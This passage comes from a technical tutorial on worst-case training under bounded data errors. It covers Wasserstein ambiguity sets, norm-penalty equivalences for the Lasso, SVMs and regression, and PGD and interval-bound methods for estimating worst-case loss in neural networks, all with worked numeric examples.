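With an average budget of 0.5, the four errors may add up to 2. Dividing them equally gives an average loss of 2.25 again. Putting the whole budget on one record raises its miss to 3 and its squared loss to 9, while the other three records keep a loss of 1, so the average is (9 + 3)/4 = 3. Concentrating the errors raises the average loss more because the squared loss grows faster as the miss increases.

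In general, if the whole budget goes to a share q of the data, those points move by ε/q and the average loss is

(1 − q) · 1 + q · (1 + ε/q)² = 1 + 2ε + ε²/q

| Share of the data that moves | Distance moved | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 record in 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 record in 100 | 50 | 27 |
| 1 record in 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,502 |

With a fixed average budget, the worst case grows in proportion to the number of records. It also resembles measurement error less and less, because a single record moves very far while all the others stay where they are.

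The full 1-Wasserstein ball is larger still. It also limits average movement, but it lets an adversary split a record and move only a tiny part of its weight. The share q can then be as small as we like, so if the data are unbounded, the worst case is infinite. Limiting the possible values makes the worst case finite. If no point can move further than 10, the worst case moves 5% of the weight by 10, and the average loss is 7.

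The worst case under a shared budget is at least as large as under separate budgets of the same size, because the shared budget can always be divided so that every point gets ε. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) proves, for every finite order, that the worst case over the shared ball is at least the average of the worst cases over separate balls around the individual records.

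### When a shared budget does no extra harm

If we replace squared loss with absolute loss in the same example, the average is (1 − q) + q · (1 + ε/q) = 1 + ε for every q. So the worst case is 1.5 whether the adversary spreads the budget or concentrates it. More generally, Kuhn and colleagues show that for a convex loss with steepest slope L and unbounded data, the worst case over a 1-Wasserstein ball is the ordinary average loss plus εL.

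An adversary may be unable to reach this value exactly. For example, a loss might ignore misses of up to 1 and then grow with slope 1, so the loss for a miss of r is max(|r| − 1, 0). Suppose all four predictions are exactly right, again with a dual norm of 1 and ε = 0.5.

- With per-point budgets, no miss can exceed 0.5, so the worst average loss is 0.
- With an average budget over whole records, one miss can grow to 2. This costs 1, and the average is 0.25.
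- Over the full 1-Wasserstein ball, moving a share q by 0.5/q gives an average of 0.5 − q. This approaches 0.5 as q shrinks but never reaches it.

*Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) gives a condition under which the last two worst cases are equal in linear regression. For every choice of weights, at least one training record must lie where the loss already has its steepest slope. The adversary can then use the whole budget on that record, raising the loss at the highest possible rate, and gains nothing by splitting the record. The example does not meet the condition because all four records lie on the flat part of the loss.

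When the condition fails, the larger set can be easier to work with. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues knew of no general efficient method for the average budget over whole records unless the loss is piecewise linear. The worst case over the full Wasserstein ball can still be computed in polynomial time for many common losses.

Splitting also makes no difference if the loss is concave in the data and the possible values form a convex set. Moving a whole record to the average of several destinations then gives at least as high a loss as splitting it among them, without increasing the average distance moved. Bennouna and Van Parys note that in this case the 1-Wasserstein worst case is exactly the worst case over errors with a limited average size. Squared and absolute losses are convex in the data, so this result doesn't cover them.

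Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, give an example with no worst distribution. As ever smaller amounts of probability move ever further away, the expected loss approaches its upper limit, but no distribution attains it. A modeller who wants to inspect the worst case, perhaps as a stress test, therefore has no worst-case distribution to examine.

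### An average with a price on movement

Shared budgets do lead to an average of modified losses, but the modification is different. For a Wasserstein ball of finite order p, Mehrabi and colleagues use the following formula:

worst case = minimum over γ ≥ 0 of { γεᵖ + average over records of max over z′ [ℓ(θ, z′) − γ · distance(z, z′)ᵖ] }

The number γ sets how heavily the formula penalises movement. Each record may move any distance, rather than only up to a fixed limit, but the formula subtracts from its loss a penalty for the distance moved. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes the result as an empirical risk in which the worst penalised perturbation replaces each sample. The same γ applies to all records, which links them, and the modeller has to find γ as well as θ.

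For order 2 and the four misses of 1, the best multiplier is γ = 3. Each record then moves by 0.5, which gives a squared loss of 2.25 and a penalty of 0.75, leaving 1.5. Adding γε² = 0.75 brings the worst case to 2.25, the same as with per-point budgets. For order 1, the penalty is proportional to distance, so the squared loss outgrows it for any γ and the maximum is infinite.

The agreement at order 2 occurs only because the misses are equal. For linear regression with squared loss and errors in the inputs, Mehrabi and colleagues derive the general formula

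worst case = (root-mean-square miss + ε · ‖θ‖₂)²

If the four misses are 0, 0, 0 and 2, the root-mean-square miss is still 1, so the formula still gives a worst-case average squared loss of 2.25. Under the shared limit, the worst case moves only the fourth record, by 1. Per-point budgets instead give misses of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, with an average squared loss of 1.75. Raising the order shrinks the ball, so the worst-case loss cannot rise. Here it falls from infinity at order 1 to 2.25 at order 2 and 1.75 at order ∞.

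### Conditions for the reduction

The budgets must be separable, meaning that the errors allowed on one record do not depend on the errors in the others. They can differ in size, so a record from a precise instrument and one from a rough instrument can each have their own noise set, and the proof stays the same. The quantity we maximise must also be an average of single-record losses. Some ranking methods use a loss that compares pairs of records, which puts the same error into several terms, so we can no longer maximise each term separately.

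A shared budget violates separability and makes the average inflated loss lower than the true worst case, while other links between the errors make it higher. Suppose the modeller in the two-value example knows that the instrument shifts every value by the same unknown amount, at most 0.5. Any such shift moves one of the two values, −0.5 and +0.5, closer to θ = 0 and the other away from it by the same amount, so the average loss stays at 0.5. The average inflated loss is 1, because it is calculated as if the two values could move in opposite directions. It is still a valid bound, but twice as large as necessary. Limits on an input's errors across all records, which lead to the Lasso, and limits on the fraction of false points also link the records and need their own formulas.

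The reduction works for any noise set, but the guarantee also requires that the set be known and contain the real errors. In the two-value example with ε = 0.3, the average inflated loss at θ = 0 is 0.8, which is below the clean loss of 1.

Finally, the proof picks an error that attains the maximum for each record. Bennouna and Van Parys ensure that such an error exists by assuming a continuous loss and a closed, bounded set of possible data. Without such assumptions, there may be no maximum. For example, a length that rounds to 3 may be anything from 2.5 up to, but not including, 3.5, so for θ = 2 and absolute loss, the loss can come as close to 1.5 as we like without reaching it. The reduction still holds if we replace each maximum with the least upper bound, since we can pick errors that come arbitrarily close to it for every record at once, although we may then be unable to name a worst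 data set.

### Convexity in the parameters

If the ordinary loss is convex in θ for every data point, the inflated loss is too. For each fixed error n, ℓ(θ, z − n) is a convex function of θ, and the pointwise maximum of any collection of convex functions is convex. Averaging over the records preserves convexity, so every local minimum of the average inflated loss is a global minimum, as in ordinary training with a convex loss.

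The inflated loss can be hard to evaluate even when it is convex in θ, because evaluating it requires maximising over the errors. If the loss is also convex in the data and the noise set is a box, some corner of the box attains the maximum, but a box in 100 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰ corners. The amount of computation needed for worst-case training therefore depends mainly on whether the loss and the noise set allow a faster way to find the maximum.

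## Exact formulas for linear regression and linear classification

For linear models, a short formula replaces the search over the noise set, even if that set is a box with 2¹⁰⁰ corners. The loss depends on the inputs x only through the prediction θ · x, and errors in a ball of radius ε can shift that prediction by any amount from −s to +s, where

s = ε × (dual norm of θ)

We therefore only have to search an interval. For the earlier weights θ = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, s is 0.5 under ℓ₂ noise (errors bounded in the ℓ₂ norm) and 0.7 under ℓ∞ noise.

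In regression, let r = |y − θ · x| be the absolute residual. At the true inputs the residual may be larger by up to s, so any loss that grows with it is highest at r + s. In classification with labels +1 and −1, the margin m = y(θ · x) is positive when the model picks the right class. The worst input error lowers the margin by s, so any loss that falls as the margin rises is highest at m − s.

| Loss | Ordinary | Inflated | Example, no noise | ℓ₂ noise | ℓ∞ noise |
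|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | r | r + s | 6 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Squared | r² | (r + s)² | 36 | 42.25 | 44.89 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | max(0, 1 − m + s) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | ln(1 + e^(s − m)) | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Both regression examples have inputs (1, 2) and target 1. The prediction is 3 − 8 = −5, so the miss is 6. Under ℓ∞ noise, the worst true inputs are (0.9, 2.1), which give a prediction of −5.7 and a miss of 6.7. Both classification examples have inputs (1, 0.5) and label +1, so the margin is 3 − 2 = 1.

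Most linear models also have an intercept, a constant added to every prediction. It doesn't multiply any noisy input, so it doesn't enter the dual norm. If the target may also be wrong by up to η, independently of the inputs, the worst miss is r + s + η. Bertsimas and Copenhaver similarly treat errors in the target as a change of loss function, and then study only errors in the inputs.

### Absolute loss gains a norm penalty

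The shift s depends on the model but is the same for every record. With absolute loss, it therefore comes out of the average:

average inflated loss = average miss + ε × (dual norm of θ)

This is ordinary regularisation with a penalty strength equal to the noise radius. If each input may be wrong by up to 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 times the ℓ₁ norm of the weights, so its strength needs no tuning. A limit η on errors in the target would add η to the loss of every model, so it would not change which model is chosen.

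Bennouna and Van Parys derive this formula for ℓ₂ noise and call the result ridge regularisation, but ridge regression penalises the *square* of the ℓ₂ norm. If the unsquared penalty with strength ε gives weights of norm 5, the squared penalty gives the same weights at strength ε/(2 × 5), because the slopes of the two penalties match at that norm. This conversion requires the norm of the solution, so the accuracy of the measurements alone does not determine the strength of the squared penalty. The unsquared penalty also sets all the weights to exactly zero once ε is large enough, whereas ridge regression does so only in the limit of infinite strength (unless zero already fits best).

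### Squared loss gains a cross term

Expanding the square gives

average inflated loss = average of r² + 2s × (average miss) + s²

The last term is a squared norm penalty, as in ridge regression. The middle term multiplies the norm of the weights by the size of the prediction errors, and it is usually larger than the last term. In the example with ℓ₂ noise, the three terms are 36, 6 and 0.25. Unlike the ridge penalty, which depends only on the weights, the penalty here also grows as the model fits worse.

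The cross term can push the weights up. Suppose three parcels each weigh 1 kg on a scale that is accurate to 0.1 kg, and they cost 10, 13 and 13 to send. We model the cost with a single price per kilogram, θ. Least squares gives the mean, θ = 12, and adding a penalty on the size of θ, as in ridge regression or with any other norm, gives 12 or less at any strength. Minimising the average inflated loss gives 12.16, which no such penalty can produce. As θ moves from the mean towards the median of 13, the average absolute error falls, and near 12 this lowers the inflated loss by more than the larger weight raises it.

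In other data sets the difference is barely visible. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, fitted models to records of 442 diabetes patients with ten inputs each. They compared worst-case training under ℓ∞ noise with the Lasso, which adds an ℓ₁ penalty to the squared loss. When they plotted the weights against the radius or the penalty strength, the two sets of curves were almost indistinguishable. The outcomes in these data are all positive, and the inputs had been centred to average zero. As long as no prediction exceeds its outcome, the average miss then equals the average outcome, whatever the weights are. The cross term is therefore a fixed multiple of the ℓ₁ norm, like the Lasso penalty. In the parcel example, the parcel weights were not centred and one prediction exceeded its outcome, so this equivalence did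 not hold.

Ribeiro and colleagues also analyze very small and very large radii. When there are more inputs than records and the records' inputs are linearly independent, worst-case training fits every record exactly for any radius up to a threshold. Of all the models that fit exactly, it selects the one with the smallest dual norm. Ridge regression, by contrast, leaves some misses at any positive penalty. The two methods differ because (r + s)² has slope 2s at r = 0, so even a tiny miss raises the loss roughly in proportion to its size, while r² has slope zero there.

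With the single record x = (1, 2), y = 1 and ℓ₂ noise, the fit is exact for every radius up to √5 (about 2.24), the distance from x to the zero input, where the weights have no effect. A modeller who uses worst-case training because the records are noisy may therefore still get a model that fits those noisy records exactly. The reported loss is not zero, however, because every record still contributes s².

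At the other extreme, all the weights are zero exactly when

ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ / (sum of the absolute outcomes)

Each entry of Xᵀy is the sum, over all records, of one input times the outcome, and the norm is the one used to bound the errors. For the parcels, the threshold is 36/36 = 1 kg, the error at which a parcel's true weight could be zero.

### Budgets between separate and fully shared

For the order-2 Wasserstein ball, the worst-case squared loss is (root-mean-square error + s)². Minimising it is the same as minimising its square root, root-mean-square error + s, which has no cross term and where the penalty s is an unsquared norm. Under ℓ∞ noise, this is the square-root Lasso.

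Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, prove a formula that covers every order p from 2 to infinity:

worst case = largest average of (rᵢ + tᵢ × dual norm of θ)², where the average of tᵢᵖ is at most εᵖ

Each record i has its own radius tᵢ, and the order determines how unequal these radii can be. For the earlier misses of 0, 0, 0 and 2, the worst-case loss at order 4 occurs when the fourth record moves by 0.68 and the others by 0.34 each. This loss is 1.88, compared with 2.25 at order 2 and 1.75 with separate budgets.

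Separate budgets and the order-2 ball give similar results for typical data. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) gives the expected inflated loss for normally distributed data. For such data, the average miss is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the root-mean-square miss, so the cross term is about 80% as large with separate budgets as with the order-2 ball. With a root-mean-square miss of 6 and s = 0.5, the worst-case loss is 41.04 for separate budgets and 42.25 for the order-2 ball.

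These methods share a practical advantage over the Lasso. The Lasso's usual error guarantees require setting its penalty strength from the variance of the random errors in the outcomes, which is rarely known. Stefansson and colleagues prove guarantees for all orders from 2 up that don't require this variance. Their smallest valid radius is proportional to the correlation between the outcome errors and the inputs, divided by the size of the outcome errors. Doubling the errors doubles both quantities, so the radius stays the same. The average squared error of the fitted predictions then falls at a rate of 1/√T in general, and 1/T under extra conditions on the inputs and the number of nonzero true weights.

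However, these guarantees apply to exact inputs with random errors in the *outcomes*, and they require the radius to shrink as the number of records grows. A radius that represents measurement error doesn't shrink with more records: for a scale accurate to 0.1 kg, it stays at 0.1 kg. The results support the formula as a form of regularisation, but they don't show how well it works with noisy inputs.

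### Hinge loss and the support vector machine

A soft-margin support vector machine is a linear classifier that minimises the average hinge loss plus a penalty on the norm of the weights. The average inflated hinge loss is nearly the same. With s = 0.5, a single record contributes:

| Margin m | Hinge loss | Inflated hinge loss | Hinge loss plus penalty s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
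| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The inflated loss and the support vector machine's objective are equal for a record with a margin of up to 1. Above 1, the inflated loss falls to zero, while the support vector machine's objective still includes the full penalty, however large the margin.

Bennouna and Van Parys express the difference as a constraint. Both methods minimise s plus the average of a slack variable, one for each record, which must be at least 1 − m. In worst-case training the slack may fall as low as −s, so that a safe record cancels its share of the penalty. The support vector machine adds the constraint that no slack may be negative. (Its textbook version also squares the norm, with the same consequences as for ridge regression.)

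The extra constraint matters most when the classes are far apart. A record with margin m is m divided by the dual norm of the weights away from the decision boundary. In the example with a margin of 1, this distance is 0.2 in the ℓ₂ norm, so an error of 0.1 cannot change the predicted class. If a classifier places every record on the correct side of its boundary and more than ε away, scaling up its weights brings the average inflated hinge loss to zero. Many classifiers can usually achieve this, and worst-case training does not distinguish between them. The support vector machine's objective still favours smaller weights, and therefore a boundary far from both classes.

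A shared budget limits only the average size of the errors. It gives exactly a support vector machine under the same condition as in regression, which is that for every choice of weights, some record lies where the loss is steepest. For hinge loss, this means that some record has a margin of at most 1, which is always the case when no linear classifier can separate the classes. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues credit an earlier paper by Xu and coauthors with connecting support vector machines to noise sets that link the errors across records in this way.

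With separate budgets, the amount that inflation adds to the logistic loss depends on the record's margin, so it isn't a norm penalty either. When s = 0.5, inflation adds 0.497 for a misclassified record with a margin of −5, 0.161 at a margin of 1, and 0.004 at a margin of 5. It therefore barely penalises large weights on records that the model classifies confidently and correctly. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues obtain the usual regularised logistic regression, which adds s for every record, from a Wasserstein ball with a shared budget and fixed labels. This regularised loss is an upper bound on the average inflated loss, and the bound is loose when most margins are large.

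### The Lasso as protection against errors in each feature

The Lasso tends to set many weights to exactly zero, which makes it popular for selecting a few relevant inputs, or features, from many. Xu and colleagues prove that it solves a worst-case problem in which each feature, rather than each record, has its own noise budget.

Put the inputs in a table X with one row per record and one column per feature. Let δⱼ be the vector of errors in column j, over all T records. The budget for this feature is ‖δⱼ‖₂ ≤ cⱼ. Any single record may contain a large error in the feature if the errors elsewhere in the column are small. The objective is the ℓ₂ norm of the whole residual vector e = y − Xθ, which lists the signed misses. The theorem states that for every θ

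largest norm of the residuals = ‖e‖₂ + c₁|θ₁| + c₂|θ₂| + … + c_d|θ_d|

The first of the proof's two steps shows that the worst case is no larger than the formula. If the columns change by δ₁, …, δ_d, the residual vector becomes e − θ₁δ₁ − … − θ_dδ_d. By the triangle inequality, its norm is at most ‖e‖₂ + Σⱼ |θⱼ| · ‖δⱼ‖₂. Since ‖δⱼ‖₂ ≤ cⱼ, this is at most ‖e‖₂ + Σⱼ cⱼ|θⱼ|, which is the formula.

It remains to find errors that reach this value. Let u be the residual vector divided by its length, or any vector of length 1 if the residuals are all zero. Choose

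δⱼ = −cⱼ × (sign of θⱼ) × u

Each δⱼ has length cⱼ, so it is within the budget. Every term −θⱼδⱼ equals cⱼ|θⱼ|u, which points in the same direction as e. The lengths of these terms therefore add to the length of e, and the norm equals the formula.

In an example with two records, the residuals are 3 and 4, the weights are (3, −4), and each feature has an error budget of 0.1. The residual vector has length 5, so the unit vector in its direction is u = (0.6, 0.8). The worst errors are (−0.06, −0.08) in the first column and (0.06, 0.08) in the second, with the larger errors going to the record with the larger residual. They raise the residuals to 3.42 and 4.56. The new norm is 5.7, which equals the original 5 plus 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 4.

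With equal budgets, the result is the square-root Lasso. The standard Lasso squares the first term, but Xu and colleagues note that the two are equivalent up to a change in penalty strength. Dividing everything by √T makes the budgets easier to interpret. If the errors in feature j have a root-mean-square size of at most εⱼ, the worst-case root-mean-square residual is the observed one plus the sum of the εⱼ|θⱼ|. The penalty on each weight is therefore proportional to the error bound for its feature, so a feature known exactly has no penalty.

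This also explains why some weights are zero. At the solution, feature j has a weight of zero if the inner product of its column with u is smaller than cⱼ in absolute value. Errors within the budget could then have produced all of the feature's apparent connection with the residuals. Conversely, Xu and colleagues say that a feature keeps a nonzero weight if it is relevant under every allowed error.

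Xu and colleagues also show that if the features' error sizes ‖δ₁‖₂, …, ‖δ_d‖₂ are jointly limited in some symmetric norm, the penalty is that limit times the dual norm of the weights. For example, limiting the square root of the sum of squares of all errors in the table gives an ℓ₂ penalty, as El Ghaoui and Lebret showed in 1997. If at most k features are wrong, each by up to c, the penalty is c times the sum of the k largest absolute weights. For weights (3, −4) and one wrong feature, the penalty is 4c, compared with 7c for the Lasso.

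### A misprinted version of the theorem

Bennouna and Van Parys cite the theorem as an example of the inflated-loss approach, but they state it with a noise budget for each record. In their version, the noise nₜ in record t satisfies ‖nₜ‖₂ ≤ λ, and the worst-case root-mean-square prediction error supposedly equals the observed one plus (λ/√T) times the ℓ₁ norm of θ.

The penalty formula overstates the worst-case loss even for a single record. With weights (3, −4), an absolute residual of 6 and λ = 0.1, it gives 6 + 0.1 × 7 = 6.7, where 7 is the ℓ₁ norm of the weights. But the allowed errors are bounded in the ℓ₂ norm, which is its own dual, so the worst case uses the ℓ₂ norm of the weights and is 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.5.

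Replacing the ℓ₂ limit with an ℓ∞ limit makes the printed formula correct for one record but not in general. With 100 records that all have a miss of 6, every record can move by the full amount, so the worst root-mean-square miss would be 6.7, but the printed formula gives 6.07. The factor 1/√T is correct only if λ limits each feature's combined errors across all T records. Because this limit links the records, the Lasso is not an instance of the average inflated loss. The formulas that Bennouna and Van Parys derive later for absolute and hinge loss don't depend on this example.

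### When worst-case training equals a norm penalty

The Lasso proof hardly uses the ℓ₂ norm, and Bertsimas and Copenhaver extend it to a general theorem. Let g be the norm that measures the residuals and h any norm on the weights. Allow every table of errors Δ whose effect on the predictions satisfies g(Δθ) ≤ λh(θ) for all θ. Then

largest g(e + Δθ) = g(e) + λh(θ)

The triangle inequality again shows that the left side cannot be larger. To reach equality when g(e) is positive, choose a vector v with dual norm 1 whose inner product with θ is h(θ), and let Δ be the table whose entry in row i and column j is λeᵢvⱼ/g(e). This changes the residuals by λh(θ)/g(e) times e, so they grow without changing direction. The table also satisfies the limit for every other set of weights, because no inner product with v can exceed h. (If g(e) is zero, any direction with g = 1 takes the place of e/g(e).)

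Taking g as the ℓ₂ norm and h as the ℓ₁ norm gives the Lasso. The condition on Δ then holds exactly when every column of Δ has length at most λ. Applying the condition to a model that uses only one feature bounds that feature's column, and the triangle inequality proves the converse.

The theorem lets us read any norm penalty as protection against some set of errors, but this is less informative than it may sound, because the set is constructed from the penalty. Bertsimas and Copenhaver raise this objection themselves for the Lasso, where the ℓ₁ penalty might seem to be an artefact of the chosen errors. They reply that we get the same set if we limit the effect of the errors by λ times the number of nonzero weights, for all weights in a unit ball. This derivation produces the ℓ₁ norm without assuming it. It is a good answer for the Lasso, but a modeller with real data normally starts from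 the errors, and then there may be no matching penalty.

Bertsimas and Copenhaver determine when there is one. They measure the residuals by an ℓ_p norm, where p = 1 is the total absolute miss, p = 2 is least squares and p = ∞ is the largest miss. With at least two records, the answers are:

| Limit on the errors | Values of p for which a norm penalty is exact |
|---|---|
| Each record separately, in any ℓ_q norm | 1 and ∞ |
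| Each feature separately, in the ℓ₂ norm | 1, 2 and ∞ |
| All entries of the table together, in an ℓ_q norm | 1, q and ∞ |

Under these limits, the 1-norm and ∞-norm losses are always equivalent to a norm penalty. With absolute loss, a shift that increases an error adds the same amount whatever the error's initial size. When the loss is the largest error, only one record counts. For norms between 1 and ∞, the increase depends on how the errors are distributed over the records. Least squares with separate budgets is therefore never equivalent to a norm penalty, which agrees with the cross term found above.

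One of their counterexamples uses least squares when every entry in the table may be wrong by up to λ. This is the same as an ℓ∞ budget for each record. Take two records, the weights (3, −4) and λ = 0.1, so that each miss can grow by 0.7:

- If both misses are 6, the norm of the residuals rises from 8.49 to 9.48, an increase of 0.99.
- If the misses are 6 and 0, it rises from 6 to √(6.7² + 0.7²) = 6.74, an increase of 0.74.

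The weights are the same in both cases, so a penalty that depends only on the weights would add the same amount in both. Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that the increase lies between λ times the ℓ₁ norm of the weights and √T times that amount, which here means between 0.7 and 0.99. With 10,000 records, the upper limit is 100 times the lower one. For nonzero weights, the increase reaches the upper limit only if all the misses have the same size, which almost never happens in real data.

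They also state that the two approaches may have no solution in common at any penalty strength. This happens in the parcel example with a radius of 0.1 kg, because no norm penalty can raise the price above 12. Even when the two approaches select similar models, a penalty strength found by tuning cannot simply be converted into a noise radius.

### Where the formulas stop working

These formulas all require the prediction to be linear in the quantities that contain the errors. Many "linear" models don't meet this requirement because they also use squares or products of measurements. Suppose a model predicts 2x − x², and the recorded x is 1 with an error of up to 0.1. The prediction at the true x lies between 0.99 and 1, so the largest shift is 0.01. If we treat x and x² as separate inputs with errors of up to 0.1 and 0.21, the formula gives a shift of 2 × 0.1 + 0.21 = 0.41. This is a valid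 upper bound but 41 times too large, because an error in x changes both terms and the changes nearly cancel.

The formulas also assume that every point in the ball is possible. If the worst error would make a black pixel darker, the true inflated loss is lower than the formula gives. For a box of errors, we can correct this by cutting off the impossible part of each input's interval. We then find the highest prediction by choosing the end of each interval that raises it, find the lowest by choosing the opposite ends, and take the larger of the two losses. This takes only two passes through the inputs.

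## Approximating the inflated loss for neural networks

A neural network passes its inputs through several layers. Each layer computes weighted sums and applies a nonlinear function, most often ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a linear model, an input error has the same effect on the prediction whatever the inputs are, which is why the inflated loss has a formula. In a ReLU network, the effect depends on which units are active (have a positive sum), and the error itself can switch units on or off.

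For a fixed pattern of active units the network is linear, and it is easy to find the error that most favours a given wrong class. But if the errors can switch 100 units on or off, there may be up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proves that finding the worst error for a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Modellers therefore have to estimate the inflated loss.

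A tiny network is enough to compare the estimates. It has one input x and two hidden units, and its loss is

ReLU(x) + 3 · ReLU(−x)

The record is x = 0.5, with an error of up to 1.5, so the true input lies between −1 and 2. The loss is 0.5 at the record, 2 at the upper end and 3 at the lower end, so the inflated loss is 3. With one input we can check both ends, but an image has far too many corners to check, and in a real network the worst point may not be a corner.

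### Projected gradient descent

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues use to search the ball around each record for a point with a high loss. (The search climbs the loss, so it is descent only on the negative loss.) With ℓ∞ noise it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the ball around the recorded inputs.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs. Each entry shows whether raising that input would raise or lower the loss.
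3. Move every input by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result onto the ball: if an input has left its allowed interval, move it back to the nearest end.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Update the weights with an ordinary training step, computed at the final point instead of at the record.

Step 3 uses only the sign of each gradient entry, which gives the largest first-order increase in the loss among all moves that change no input by more than α. For an ℓ₂ ball, the search instead follows the gradient, rescaled to length α, and the projection shortens the total error to length ε if it exceeds ε.

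On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A pixel recorded at 100 may then lie between 92 and 108. If the search starts the pixel at 103 and keeps raising it, the first two steps take it to 105 and 107. The third would take it to 109, so the projection moves it back to 108.

In the tiny network, the slope at the record is +1, so a search that starts there climbs to x = 2 and returns a loss of 2. The true worst loss is 3, at x = −1, and only a search that starts below zero reaches it. A third of random starts are below zero.

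### Danskin's theorem

Step 6 treats the worst point as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, justifies this. Let g(θ, n) be the loss of model θ when the error is n, and let φ(θ) be its maximum over all n in N. The theorem requires that N is closed and bounded, that g has a gradient in θ for every n, and that this gradient is continuous in θ and n together. If a single error n* attains the maximum, then

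gradient of φ at θ = gradient of g(θ, n*) with n* held fixed

The reason is that φ is never below g(·, n*) and equals it at the current θ. The two surfaces touch there without crossing, so they have the same slope.

If several errors tie for the worst, φ has a kink. Its slope in any direction is then the largest of the slopes for the tied errors, and a step based on only one of them can raise the inflated loss. Suppose two errors tie, with gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 1). A step against the first gradient, in the direction (−3, −1), lowers the first loss but raises the second, and so raises the maximum. The direction (0, −1) lowers both. This contradicts the inference Mądry and colleagues draw from the theorem, that a step against the gradient at any worst point lowers the inflated loss. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the problem and a 2023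 remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, which combines several worst points to approximate the direction of steepest descent.

Neural networks also violate the theorem's other assumptions. The ReLU has no gradient at zero, which Mądry and colleagues dismiss because training almost never lands exactly there. The larger problem is that PGD may stop at a local maximum. The theorem then applies only to the part of the ball where the loss is highest at that point. In the tiny network, an update at x = 2 can lower the loss there and leave the loss of 3 at x = −1 unchanged. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that solving the inner problem poorly can make the update misleading, and adds that practitioners usually stop the search early anyway.

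Each update also makes the altered points it used out of date. *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the final inflated loss that includes a term for how far the altered data move between iterations. In practice, the updates mostly work. When Mądry and colleagues trained this way, the loss at the points PGD found fell steadily.

### Why the guarantee no longer follows

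Every point in the ball has a loss no higher than the inflated loss, so a search can only give a lower estimate:

loss found by the search ≤ inflated loss

The clean loss, computed on the clean versions of the training points, is also at most the average inflated loss. This shared upper bound does not determine whether the clean loss or the value returned by the search is larger. In the tiny network, the search starting from the recorded input returns 2, but if the true input is −1, the clean loss is 3.

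If the noise is not adversarial, the lower estimate may still be high enough. When the true input is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 2, its loss averages 1.17 and exceeds 2 only one time in nine. But this argument assumes a distribution for the errors, which the worst-case approach was meant to avoid.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the starting point by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The final points were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. A much higher peak is therefore unlikely, but still possible. A longer search also finds more errors. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one of their networks classified 93.2% of images correctly after one run of 40 steps per image, and 89.3% after 20 runs of 100 steps.

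Piat, Fadili and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Regularized Robust Optimization*, point out that the usual iterative searches have no guarantee, and replace the maximum with a smooth average over random points in the ball:

τ · ln(average of exp(loss / τ))

As τ shrinks, the highest losses dominate the smooth average. In the tiny network, the average is 1.45 for τ = 1 and 2.55 for τ = 0.1, and it approaches 3 as τ shrinks further. They prove that training converges to a point where the slope is zero, without assuming convexity, provided that τ shrinks and the number of samples grows at suitable rates. However, the smooth average never exceeds the maximum, so it is still a lower estimate at any stage of training. For an image with thousands of inputs, random points also rarely fall close to the worst one.

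### Upper estimates from intervals and lines

To keep the guarantee, we need a number that is never *below* the inflated loss. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes one by tracking the range of values that each unit can take. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sets out, a layer with weights W and constants b turns intervals with centres μ and radii r into intervals with

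new centres = Wμ + b, and new radii = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then acts on both ends of each interval. For a classifier, the method ends with a lower bound on how far the correct class's score exceeds each of the others, and the loss at those bounds is the upper estimate.

In the tiny network, x lies between −1 and 2, so ReLU(x) is at most 2 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1. The upper estimate is 2 + 3 · 1 = 5, but the true value is 3. The estimate is too high because the first unit reaches its maximum at x = 2 and the second at x = −1, and x can't take both values at once.

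Linear relaxations avoid some of this looseness by keeping track of how each unit depends on the input. They bound each ReLU from above by the straight line joining its values at the two ends of its interval. In the tiny network, the lines are (2/3)(x + 1) for the first unit and (2 − x)/3 for the second. The bound on the loss is therefore

(2/3)(x + 1) + 3 · (2 − x)/3 = 8/3 − x/3

This is highest at x = −1, where it equals 3. The bound is exact here, but in deeper networks the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up. According to *Position* (2025), linear relaxations are typically tighter than intervals, but intervals apply to more kinds of network.

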